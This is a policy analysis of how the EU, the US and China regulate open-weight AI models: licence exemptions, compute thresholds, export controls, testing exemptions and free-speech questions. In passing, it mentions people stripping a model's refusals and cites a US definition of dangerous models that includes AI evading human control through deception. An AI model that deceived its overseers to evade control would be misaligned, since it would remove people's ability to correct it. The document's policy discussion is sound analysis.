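The one-third rule is reasonable for documentation, since a small change needs little new paperwork. It works less well for safety, because stripping a model's refusals and publishing the result almost never takes a third of the original computing. The Commission could still treat someone who does this as a provider, since its underlying test mentions a change in systemic risk and the computing figure is only indicative. However, modifiers who stay below the published figure have little reason to expect this.

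The rule also works differently for closed models, because the developer keeps the weights even when a customer fine-tunes them. The Commission says control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification, so OpenAI could remain responsible for changes that customers make through its service.

### Olmo 3, gpt-oss and Llama 4 under the AI Act

No regulator has published a decision that settles the matter for these three models, but the criteria are clear enough to apply. An H100 chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so multiplying that rate by the chip time a developer reports gives an upper limit on the training compute.

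| | Olmo 3 | gpt-oss | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence meets the Commission's conditions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training compute of the largest run | At most about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | At most about 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (Scout) |
| Exemption | Yes, if the Act covers the model at all | Probably | No |

The figure for Olmo 3 comes from the chip time Ai2 reported. The Act may not apply to Olmo 3 at all. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and used only for scientific research, and a developer places a model on the market only in the course of a commercial activity. Ai2 is a non-profit research institute, but it lets companies use its models commercially, so it's unclear whether either provision covers Olmo 3. If the Act does apply, Ai2 easily qualifies for the exemption.

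OpenAI's model card gives 2.1 million chip-hours for training the larger gpt-oss model. Those hours could provide at most less than 10²⁵ FLOP, although they may not include the compute OpenAI used to generate private training data with other models. The model's Apache 2.0 licence meets the Commission's conditions, and its weights, architecture and usage information are public. OpenAI therefore probably needs only a copyright policy and a training summary for gpt-oss.

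Llama 4 does not qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemptions. The limit of 700 million users in Meta's licence matches one of the Commission's examples of a disqualifying term. The licence also excludes people and companies in the EU, and Meta asks for personal information before a download, which could count as monetisation. Llama 4 Scout would need about two and a half times its estimated compute to reach the systemic-risk threshold, so Meta has all the ordinary duties for it but not the additional ones for systemic-risk models.

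Meta's exclusion of the EU probably doesn't free it from those duties. If an American company builds Llama 4 into a product and sells it in Europe, the European Commission treats the model as on the EU market and Meta as its provider. Meta could pass the duties to the other company only by clearly forbidding such use, but its policy lets people in the EU use finished products that contain the model.

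The exemption is closer to the G7's Open Weights AI tier than to either of its open source tiers, because a developer can qualify without publishing training code or data. The law therefore treats gpt-oss as open, although the model doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. The Commission also appears to accept some safety restrictions that both the Initiative and the G7 ministers reject, so BLOOM might qualify under EU law but under neither of their definitions. A developer could also publish everything the Initiative asks for and still not be exempt, if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

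### What the exemption rewards

Critics worry that developers will call their models open to escape regulation. inno3 argues that the Act's definition guarantees neither access to training data nor a practical way to replicate a model, and that it encourages openwashing by companies such as Meta. The Commission's guidelines largely address the complaint about Meta, whose user limit now disqualifies it, but not the complaint about data.

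The legal benefit of the label is also modest. Linux Foundation Europe, which represents open source developers, warns in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* that the exemptions are "not blank cheques". Developers must still deal with copyright and training content, the subjects most likely to cause them legal trouble, and those with the most powerful models get no relief. The exemptions are worth most to small developers outside the EU, who would otherwise have to appoint a representative and keep detailed records for regulators. Google and Meta both switched to Apache 2.0 for recent models, which fits the incentive to qualify for the exemptions, although Google said it chose the licence for the freedom it gives developers.

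Defenders of the exemption can reply that it rewards real disclosure. Anyone can download gpt-oss, test it and report what it does, whereas outsiders can test GPT-5 only through OpenAI's service. A company that builds on gpt-oss also has the usage information it needs, so it would gain less from separate documentation.

That is a good argument for dropping the duty to inform other companies, but a poor one for dropping the technical documentation. Regulators want those documents because they describe how the developer trained and tested the model, which public weights don't show. OpenAI discloses the finished model by releasing its weights, and is then excused from documenting how it made the model. Ai2 has already published that information, so the exemption spares it only a formality and regulators lose nothing. Lawmakers could have limited the documentation exemption to developers like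 Ai2 by requiring public training code or a full account of the training process.

Exempt developers must still cooperate with the Commission, which can ask them for information. This reduces the practical loss from the exemption, though developers who have not kept records may have less to hand over.

### The 2026 amendments and enforcement

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law meant to simplify the Act. Lawmakers adopted the Omnibus on 8 July and it took effect on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The Commission's updated text of Article 53 marks no changes, so the article's exemption for open models remains the same.

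The Digital Omnibus on AI affects open-source systems indirectly. It bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026 according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The bans are in Article 5, so an open-source licence doesn't exempt a developer from them. The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which apply to open-source products too. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

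The Commission gained its enforcement powers over models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order a developer to reduce risks and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Two days earlier, it had opened a channel for companies that build on a model to complain about its provider (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). It handles these complaints confidentially and prefers to try informal cooperation first, so it is unclear whether it has yet acted against the developer of an open model.

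Meta has longer to comply for Llama 4 than OpenAI has for gpt-oss. Developers have until 2 August 2027 for models that were on the EU market before August 2025, which should include Llama 4. OpenAI released gpt-oss a few days after the duties began, so the Commission can already enforce them for that model. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but for an open-weight model this would only stop the developer from offering new downloads.

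## How does the United States government treat open-weight models?

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's. Its policy on open-weight models consists of executive orders, agency reports, export rules and decisions that officials announce in private meetings. A new president can reverse most of it. In 2023 officials were studying these models as a security question, and by 2025 the government was promoting them as a national asset. In 2026 some officials also began to describe Chinese open-weight models as a threat.

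### "Widely available" weights in the 2023 executive order

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. One section concerned "dual-use foundation models" whose weights are "widely available", for example because somebody has posted them online. Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many tasks, and dual-use ones have dangerous uses as well as ordinary ones.

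The definition, printed in the Federal Register (2023), covers models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses.

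This definition does not depend on the licence, so Meta's restrictions on Llama 4 would make no difference. The larger gpt-oss model, Llama 4 Scout and the larger Olmo 3 model all have enough parameters to qualify. It is harder to say whether they are dangerous enough. OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous before releasing it, which is close to the test that the definition implies, and the model was still not dangerous enough by the company's own standard.

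Biden also required developers of potential dual-use models to tell the government about their training, their protection of the weights and their safety test results. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, or more than 10²³ FLOP if they were trained mainly on biological sequences. Olmo 3, gpt-oss and Llama 4 Scout were each trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

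Biden ordered a study of models with public weights but did not order restrictions on them. He saw "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks", such as users removing a model's safeguards, and gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and recommend a policy.

### Monitoring instead of restriction

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications policy, published the study on 30 July 2024. The agency had considered restricting the weights of dual-use models, monitoring them and preparing to respond, or accepting and promoting openness. In a fact sheet, NTIA (2024) supported wide availability and advised against restricting any existing model.

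NTIA based its decision on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. Its *Recommendations* found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions, but also too little evidence to rule out restrictions on future models. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and act on it. For each risk, such as help with biological weapons, officials would choose warning signs, set a threshold for each one and prepare responses in advance.

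The measures NTIA wanted officials to track included the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. If a closed model learns to write working cyberattacks in January and an open one does so in September, officials have eight months to decide what to do. A restriction imposed after that achieves much less, because people already have copies. NTIA therefore wanted the government to study the strongest closed models as a preview of what open ones would soon do, and to decide which models should be tested before developers published their weights.

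NTIA also warned against relying on a model's size. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beat the older Llama 2 with 70 billion on several benchmarks, but only the older model was large enough to meet Biden's definition.

The agency acknowledged a gap in its case, which is that evidence justifying a restriction might arise only after models with the dangerous ability were already available. NTIA also thought a ban would stop researchers from gathering the evidence they needed. That argument is good for common harms such as fraud, which people can observe as they build up, but poor for a rare catastrophe, because the first clear evidence could be the disaster itself. Monitoring closed models would partly solve this problem, but NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

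### The export rule that spared published weights

On 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published a rule on advanced chips and models, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule created a new category, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies would need a licence to send these weights to any country, with exceptions for trusted destinations and for recipients that met security conditions. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, the category began at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, roughly double that of the most advanced models at the time.

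The agency exempted open-weight models and cited NTIA's report. It also let foreigners keep using closed models through an API, because it was worried about stolen weights, which thieves can copy and send anywhere immediately. The June 2026 order against Anthropic did almost the reverse by restricting the use of models whose weights had never left the company.

A sufficiently strong open release would also have exempted some closed models from the controls. To find out whether a closed model needed a licence, its developer would have had to compare it with published open-weight models, which The National Law Review suggested could be difficult.

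*The Open Weight Paradox* argues that exemptions like these made the rule largely symbolic. A company that needed a licence to send its weights to one customer abroad could publish them to the world without one. The criticism is fair if the aim was to keep powerful models out of China, but the agency was mainly protecting weights that companies wanted to keep secret, and few companies would give away a valuable model to avoid a licence.

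The rule never took practical effect because Commerce announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. In June 2026 Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the administration was still not enforcing the rule's controls on models. The exemption for published weights survives because it also follows from an older, more general part of the export regulations.

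### Open models as a strategic asset

President Donald Trump cancelled Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In July 2025 his White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which set out a more favourable policy on open models. Officials argued that open models have "geostrategic value" because companies and researchers around the world might settle on them as their standard tools. They wanted the leading open models to be American and reflect American values. They let developers decide whether to release their weights, but promised federal support, including better access to computing power for start-ups and researchers.

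The plan describes open-source and open-weight models together, as models that anyone in the world may download and modify. By that description, gpt-oss and Olmo 3 are equally open, although Ai2 released its training data and OpenAI did not. The description fits Llama 4 less well because Meta excluded the EU.

Officials were more wary of Chinese models. They asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, to check whether these models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions. CAISI also compares their abilities with those of American models, which helps measure the runway that NTIA had described.

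### Kimi K3 and the accusations against Moonshot

Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. According to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, K3 was the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

CAISI has estimated a somewhat larger gap for other Chinese open-weight models. In May it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models. In July it judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about equal to an American model released about six months earlier. A coding leaderboard also covers only some of a model's abilities. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading Western models on cybersecurity tests. That gap matters because officials have mostly justified intervention by citing the danger of cyberattacks.

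In July, Michael Kratsios, who directs White House science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips and improperly extracting data from American models by distillation. The United States restricts the sale of Blackwell chips to China.

A Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, reports both accusations without supporting evidence or a reply from Moonshot. It says it is unclear how many Blackwell chips the government thinks Moonshot has. Bloomberg previously reported that Moonshot uses about 20,000 Nvidia chips under an agreement with Alibaba, but this article doesn't specify the type of chip or whether the arrangement breaks any law.

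If the accusations are true, they lead to different remedies. Smuggling chips breaks export law, and the government can pursue whoever supplied them. Distillation usually breaks the terms a customer accepted from a company such as Anthropic, but an American business that later downloads Kimi K3 never accepted those terms. Neither violation alone would make it illegal to run the model.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that the low prices of Chinese models are ordinary competition, and that customers will keep paying more for American models if they think those models are worth it. This answers the complaint that Chinese models are cheap, but not the complaint about copying. If Moonshot trained on answers from another company's model, its price would be low partly because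 that company had paid for some of the work. The essay accepts that the trade argument is more plausible than the other arguments against open weights.

Some officials in Washington considered restrictions on open-weight models, according to The Straits Times. The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, reported that the White House preferred banning particular Chinese models to banning all of them. Both claims come from press reports, not a published decision.

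### The testing exemption of 4 August

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 asked companies to share their most advanced models with the government before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the order does not require companies to obtain a license or approval.

White House officials told American AI companies on 4 August that this testing would not cover their Chinese rivals' open-weight models, according to Bloomberg, which cited unnamed people familiar with the closed-door meeting. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were expected to attend. The government had not published the testing framework and might keep it private, so outsiders could not check the terms.

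The report leaves the exemption's scope unclear. It begins with Chinese models but later refers to open-weight models in general. This matters for companies such as Meta, which published the weights of Muse Spark in October. If the exemption covers American models, the government would ask OpenAI to submit a closed model for review but not ask Meta to submit an open one of similar strength, even though only OpenAI could fix or withdraw its model after release.

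The exemption makes less difference for Chinese models than it seems to, because the programme is voluntary and a Chinese company is unlikely to give the American government an unreleased model. CAISI can also test any open-weight model without permission once the weights are public. The exemption only removes CAISI's chance to find problems before release, which it probably never had with Moonshot.

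The government was more demanding with closed models. In June it asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and approved the partners "customer by customer", according to a *Guardian* report cited by the news outlet SAN (2026).

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, defended a light approach, telling a security conference that open source AI had a "tremendous role" and that any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours of its approval. Bessent had a different idea, an independent body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers police their own industry. AI companies would have a large say in the body's safety reviews. Bloomberg could not establish whether it would be part of the June order's framework.

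### Should open and closed models face the same tests?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory safety reviews for both open and closed models, so the exemption was a setback for him. He has a commercial interest in the matter, but people with no closed model to sell make a similar argument. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models, foreign or domestic, "a terrible idea", but argues that rules on reducing risk should still apply to them because the ordinary use of any model poses foreseeable risks.

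The best reason to test open models before release is that nobody can recall them afterwards. Even NTIA, which opposed restricting them in 2024, wanted criteria for such tests.

Opponents mainly object to the effects on American developers. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open-weight models would favour closed ones at home and cede leadership in open models to other countries. American law could require Ai2 to submit a model for testing but could not easily require the same of a developer in Beijing. This objection is strong against expensive tests but weaker against tests limited to the most powerful models, which would probably not cover Olmo 3 and gpt-oss.

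Brookings also argues that open-weight models are not inherently less secure than closed ones. Anyone can examine them, and a closed model's guardrails can block defenders, as Hugging Face discovered after the July intrusion. Users can also run open-weight models on a car or a rescue drone, where a delay of tens of milliseconds may be too long and a lost connection could be dangerous. These are good reasons to keep open-weight models available, but they don't show that testing would do harm, because a model that passes a test would bring the same benefits.

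The argument against banning Chinese models is stronger than the argument for it. Brookings compares a ban with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices, reduced choice and slowed innovation at home while Chinese makers came to dominate elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect because a model costs almost nothing to copy and American companies already give away strong alternatives. Brookings also finds little or no evidence for the alleged threats to national security. A ban would immediately hurt businesses that use Chinese models, for a security benefit that its supporters have not yet demonstrated.

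In December 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models. It argued that industries of all kinds benefit from them, partly through lower AI costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Software companies have an interest in cheap models, and lower costs don't show how risky the models are. The appeal suggests that Congress had not settled the question of access by then.

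### Which legal tools can reach published weights?

A ban would need a legal basis, and the usual American tools fit a freely downloadable file badly.

| Tool | What it can reach | Its limits for open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on weights | Weights a company keeps secret | Published weights are exempt |
| Export controls on chips | The hardware for training future models | No effect on models already released |
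| Sanctions | Payments to, and contracts with, a named developer | Many users of a free model never deal with its developer |
| Bans on foreign technology | Companies that sell or host the product in the United States | Copies on private computers stay in use |
| Liability for hosts | Platforms and cloud services that offer the model | Users can move to services abroad |
| Licensing before release | American developers | Cannot bind foreign developers, and may conflict with free speech |

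Under the export regulations, information counts as published when it is available to the public without limits on passing it on. *The Open Weight Paradox* says that every open-weight model qualifies, and lists Llama among its examples. gpt-oss and Olmo 3 clearly qualify. Llama 4 is less certain because Meta's licence excludes people in the EU, which arguably limits who may receive the model.

Export controls are also poorly suited to banning Chinese models such as Kimi K3, because they govern what leaves the United States, not what enters it. They can still affect how Americans use those models. An engineer who pastes controlled technical data into a chatbot hosted in China may be exporting it, but one who runs the same model on a company computer sends nothing abroad. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that the controls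 can work, but only at certain chokepoints. The supply of advanced chips is the clearest candidate.

Sanctions would probably rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) lists among several laws possibly relevant to AI. The Act exempts "informational materials", and a court would have to decide whether these include model weights. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not use the Act against self-running cryptocurrency programs that nobody could own or control. Kimi K3 differs because Moonshot still licenses it, but users would have a similar argument about copies that Moonshot cannot control.

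A more useful precedent for banning foreign technology is the Commerce Department's 2024 decision to bar the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. The ban worked partly because antivirus software needs constant updates from its maker, whereas a downloaded model does not.

Officials would also have to decide whether a ban covers modified versions of a model. By mid-2026, about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face were built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to The National Law Review. Hugging Face investigated its July intrusion with a version of GLM-5.2 that Nvidia, an American company, had compressed to run faster. A ban on only the original files would be easy to avoid, but a ban on every modified version would affect thousands of American projects.

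Just Security argues that controls on American open models would force developers to check each user's identity, which would destroy open access, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. It recommends judging each model separately.

There was still no settled plan for a ban in November, when Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what one would look like and whether the government could implement it.

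### Are weights protected speech?

Requiring a licence to publish weights would raise a question from the 1990s about whether the First Amendment protects the publication of code. The government then classified strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle online, but the rules required him to register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence. He sued, and a federal judge ruled that code is speech protected by the First Amendment.

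The case is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. According to SAN, President Bill Clinton moved most commercial encryption to a less restrictive list in 1996, and an appeals panel ruled the publishing restrictions unconstitutional in 1999. But the court withdrew that opinion for a rehearing, regulators loosened the rules again before the rehearing, and the case ended without a final appellate ruling. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that the disputes of the 1990s left the government able to control intangible code in principle.

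Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights differ from Bernstein's program because people write source code partly to explain ideas to one another, while weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If so, the government could not easily stop Ai2 from publishing Olmo 3's research paper and training code, but it might be able to stop Ai2 from publishing the weights.

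Other lawyers disagree. One essay in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues that language models are made from human expression and therefore count as "pure speech". Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that a restriction serves a compelling interest and goes no further than necessary. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes the middle position that a chatbot's answers are not ordinary speech, but that some laws on weights or answers could still be unconstitutional. It reasons that a chatbot's opinion about the best Beatle, for example, is not a message from anyone at OpenAI.

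Rozenshtein's distinction seems right for someone who only runs the model. It is less convincing for researchers who study weights to learn how models work, because they exchange ideas by publishing weights. A ban on Chinese models would also affect people who want to receive them. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. If weights are speech, Americans could claim a similar right to download Kimi K3.

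According to SAN, no court had decided by mid-2026 whether the First Amendment protects model weights. The lawsuit over that June's order did not raise the issue. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme without waiting for courts to decide. Courts have traditionally expected clear criteria, quick decisions and prompt access to a judge when officials license speech. These safeguards would place little burden on the government and would protect developers even if weights turn out not to be speech.

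## What does the Chinese government mean by open source?

Chinese officials use one term, *kaiyuan* (literally "open source"), for both shared software and AI models whose developers publish only the weights. They promote such releases for reasons outside the formal definitions of open source, such as helping poorer countries and relying less on foreign suppliers, but they also want to control the technology. This is state-aligned openness, meaning open release that a government promotes, steers or limits to serve national aims. In October 2026 the government proposed export rules that set out in some detail how it would combine promotion with control.

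### One term for code and weights

In Announcement No. 48, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed controls on exports of some AI technologies. The controls would exclude technology that has already entered the public domain through open-sourcing, academic papers or similar means. The ministries do not define "open source" in the announcement or set conditions about licences, training code or training data. They seem to use "public domain" to mean that the public can obtain the technology, not that nobody holds the copyright.

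This test is much easier to pass than the Open Source Initiative's. If a Chinese company had released Llama 4, Meta's limits on who may use it would probably make no difference, because the weights would still be public. The weights of gpt-oss and Olmo 3 would pass too. The only effect of Ai2's fuller release of Olmo 3 would be that the training code and data, which are also public, would fall outside the controls as well.

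Some Chinese scholars are more precise and distinguish open-source code from open weights. Zhang Huibin, a law professor, and Xu Lei titled a June 2026 article "From Open-Source Code to Open Weights", according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), an analysis published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation. But the looser usage is common. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that companies may not "open-source", meaning that they may not publish the weights. Li Zixuan of the developer Z.ai also spoke of "open sourcing your model" when explaining why the company had begun to give its weights away.

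The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) points out that most leading Chinese developers publish weights but keep their training data, data preparation and training code private. In the G7's terms, such models are Open Weights AI or, if the licence restricts use, Weights Available AI. Chinese officials who praise "open-source AI" are therefore usually praising models that the G7 ministers and the Open Source Initiative would not call open source.

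### Shared benefit and "security and controllability"

President Xi Jinping spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. At the conference, 29 countries became founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. Cheung and Wang write that the organisation is meant to close the "intelligence gap" for developing countries, through promises Xi made in his speech and a plan from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency. The government had made similar promises in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and 2025 "AI+" plan.

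Cheung and Wang compare the new body with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China created more than a decade ago. The bank offers development finance, including loans that take years to negotiate, whereas the new organisation mainly offers access to models that anyone can already download. Zhang Huibin, a professor, is unusually frank about what China gets in return. He expects countries that adopt the models to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". If he is right, giving models away could raise China's standing, but this is his argument, not government policy.

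Openness also has a domestic purpose. Zhang and Xu argue that a Chinese ministry or bank that relies on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, can't inspect the system and may lose the service at any time. A closed Chinese model would solve the first two problems but not the third, because its developer could still cut off access. An organisation with the weights avoids all three, and can fine-tune the model on classified data. At a court roundtable in May, Gu Lingyun, a Peking University researcher, described open weights as digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty. Cheung and Wang add that open release helps make up for China's shortage of advanced chips, since developers elsewhere improve the models and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to them.

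Officials pair this support with a demand that AI be *anquan kekong*, usually translated as "secure and controllable" (*anquan* can mean either safety or security). The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson gave two main reasons for the AI controls in the export rules, in a statement that the news site Phoenix reproduced in full (凤凰网, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). One was to keep AI secure and controllable, for instance by stopping criminals from obtaining tools that write malicious code. The other was to encourage open source, cooperation and sharing, and the spokesperson cited the lighter rules for open releases as evidence.

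The ministry cites the encouragement of openness as a reason for export controls because it wants companies to know which transfers they can make freely, which it will approve quickly and which it will examine or forbid.

### The draft of 16 October 2026

China has long had a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the July 2025 edition, counts it among the three main documents listing China's controlled exports. The Commerce Ministry says it has revised the catalogue several times since 2001. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), China added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business.

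In Announcement No. 48, the ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. According to the Beijing law firm JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), companies would be barred from exporting six of the AI technologies and would need a licence to export the other 17. The licensed group includes some chip designs, software for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, AI agents that can plan tasks and use tools well enough to meet set thresholds, and translation software for Chinese minority languages.

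ChinaTalk distinguishes controls that mainly protect intellectual property, such as those on frontier models and chips, from controls that mainly protect state security, such as those on cyberattacks. It adds that Xi does not separate the two aims. In 2020 he told a study session that protecting intellectual property "weighs on national security". This helps explain why a government that promotes free models would also restrict the sale of the knowledge behind them.

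### Three tests for the most powerful models

For large models, the controls cover the weights and what the ministries call core technology. ChinaTalk lists this as important intermediate versions of the weights, the underlying source code, the architecture, and methods for training the model efficiently or running it quickly. Companies would need a licence to export any of these if the model meets at least one of three tests:

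- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- its capabilities are at a "global leading" level, which an explanatory note defines as a place in the world's top ten.

President Biden used the first figure in 2023 as the threshold for reporting duties. No Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 seems to have reached it. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold.

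The parameter test catches more models. By Epoch AI's count, four Chinese models have at least two trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The last of these shows why the two tests give different results. Its name indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which it uses 95 billion for any one token. Suppose Alibaba trained it on 40 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 4 Scout. The usual rule of thumb then gives

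6 × 95 billion × 40 trillion ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is less than a quarter of the compute threshold, and Alibaba would need to train on about 175 trillion tokens to reach it. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would exceed the threshold, at about 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Chinese developers are short of chips and favour designs that leave most parameters idle for each token, so a compute test alone would miss their strongest models.

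Developers choose the number of parameters, however, so a company could stop just short of two trillion, though this seems unlikely to matter for long. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai already have models above or near one trillion parameters, and Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion. Most Chinese flagship models will soon reach the threshold unless the ministry raises it. The ministry has promised to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue.

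The ranking test is the vaguest. The ministries refer to results from "mainstream" testing organisations and large industrial platforms in China and abroad, but name none. A model could qualify on overall performance, a specialised ability, the number of requests it receives worldwide, safety or training efficiency. Rankings often disagree, and a company might need a licence because one of them placed its model ninth for safety. The law firm Akin notes in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that the ranking applies at the time of export, so a model could become controlled, or stop being controlled, as its rivals change.

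Popularity is a particularly strange criterion for open releases, because a new model has received no requests before its release, and by the time it is popular its weights are public and therefore outside the controls. The criterion can matter only for a closed model, such as one that becomes popular as an online service before its developer wants to sell the weights.

If Olmo 3, gpt-oss and Llama 4 were Chinese and still unpublished, none would come close to meeting the first two tests. Llama 4 Maverick, the largest of them, has a fifth of the parameters required. The result of the ranking test is harder to predict because even a small model can rank highly for efficiency.

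### The training-data rules are separate

The draft also contains rules about training data, and some press accounts merge these with the three tests. The Straits Times wrote that the restrictions would cover models that were trained on "important data" and also have two trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. If that were right, a company could avoid the controls on a huge model by keeping important data out of its training.

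The detailed criteria are in an annex, so the announcement's main text and the ministry's answers don't settle this. The lawyers who analysed the annex treat the rules as separate. JT&N describes compute, size and capability as alternative conditions, any one of which can trigger the controls on core technology, and lists training data as a different ground for control.

China's data laws single out "important data", whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety, and the more sensitive "core data". Companies could not export a model that they trained on core data and offer as a service. If they trained it on important data, they would need a licence unless the data is lawfully public or the model meets four conditions. The important data must make up no more than 0.1% of the training data, must not have materially improved the model's core research abilities in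 the data's field, and must not reappear in the model's answers, and the company must have taken the necessary security measures. JT&N stresses that these exceptions don't exempt a model that also meets one of the three tests.

These rules can therefore apply to small models. A hospital group might need a licence to send abroad a medical model trained on sensitive national health records, even if it had a thousandth of Kimi K3's parameters. The data would stay in China, but the government treats the model as a possible way for the data's value to leave.

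### One model, four routes abroad

The spokesperson said the main question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. Suppose a company in Hangzhou has an unpublished model with 2.4 trillion parameters that was trained without sensitive data and has no prohibited cyber abilities. The company would face different rules for each way of giving a customer in Brazil access to the model.

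| Route abroad | Under the draft rules | Registration now |
|---|---|---|
| Online service run from China | Outside the controls | Probably not required |
| Weights licensed to the customer | Needs an export licence | Required |
| Model deployed on foreign servers | Needs a licence, possibly an automatic one if the servers are the company's own | Unclear if the company keeps full control |
| Open release of the weights | Automatic licence for the release; outside the controls afterwards | Unclear |

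With an online service, the Brazilian customer never obtains the weights. The ministry says that access through an API, a website, an app or online software is not an export of the model's technology. JT&N cautions that the company could still export technology if it sent the customer model files or controlled technical documents along with the service. The ministry's answer was about models in the restricted group, so it does not clearly cover models that companies may not export at all.

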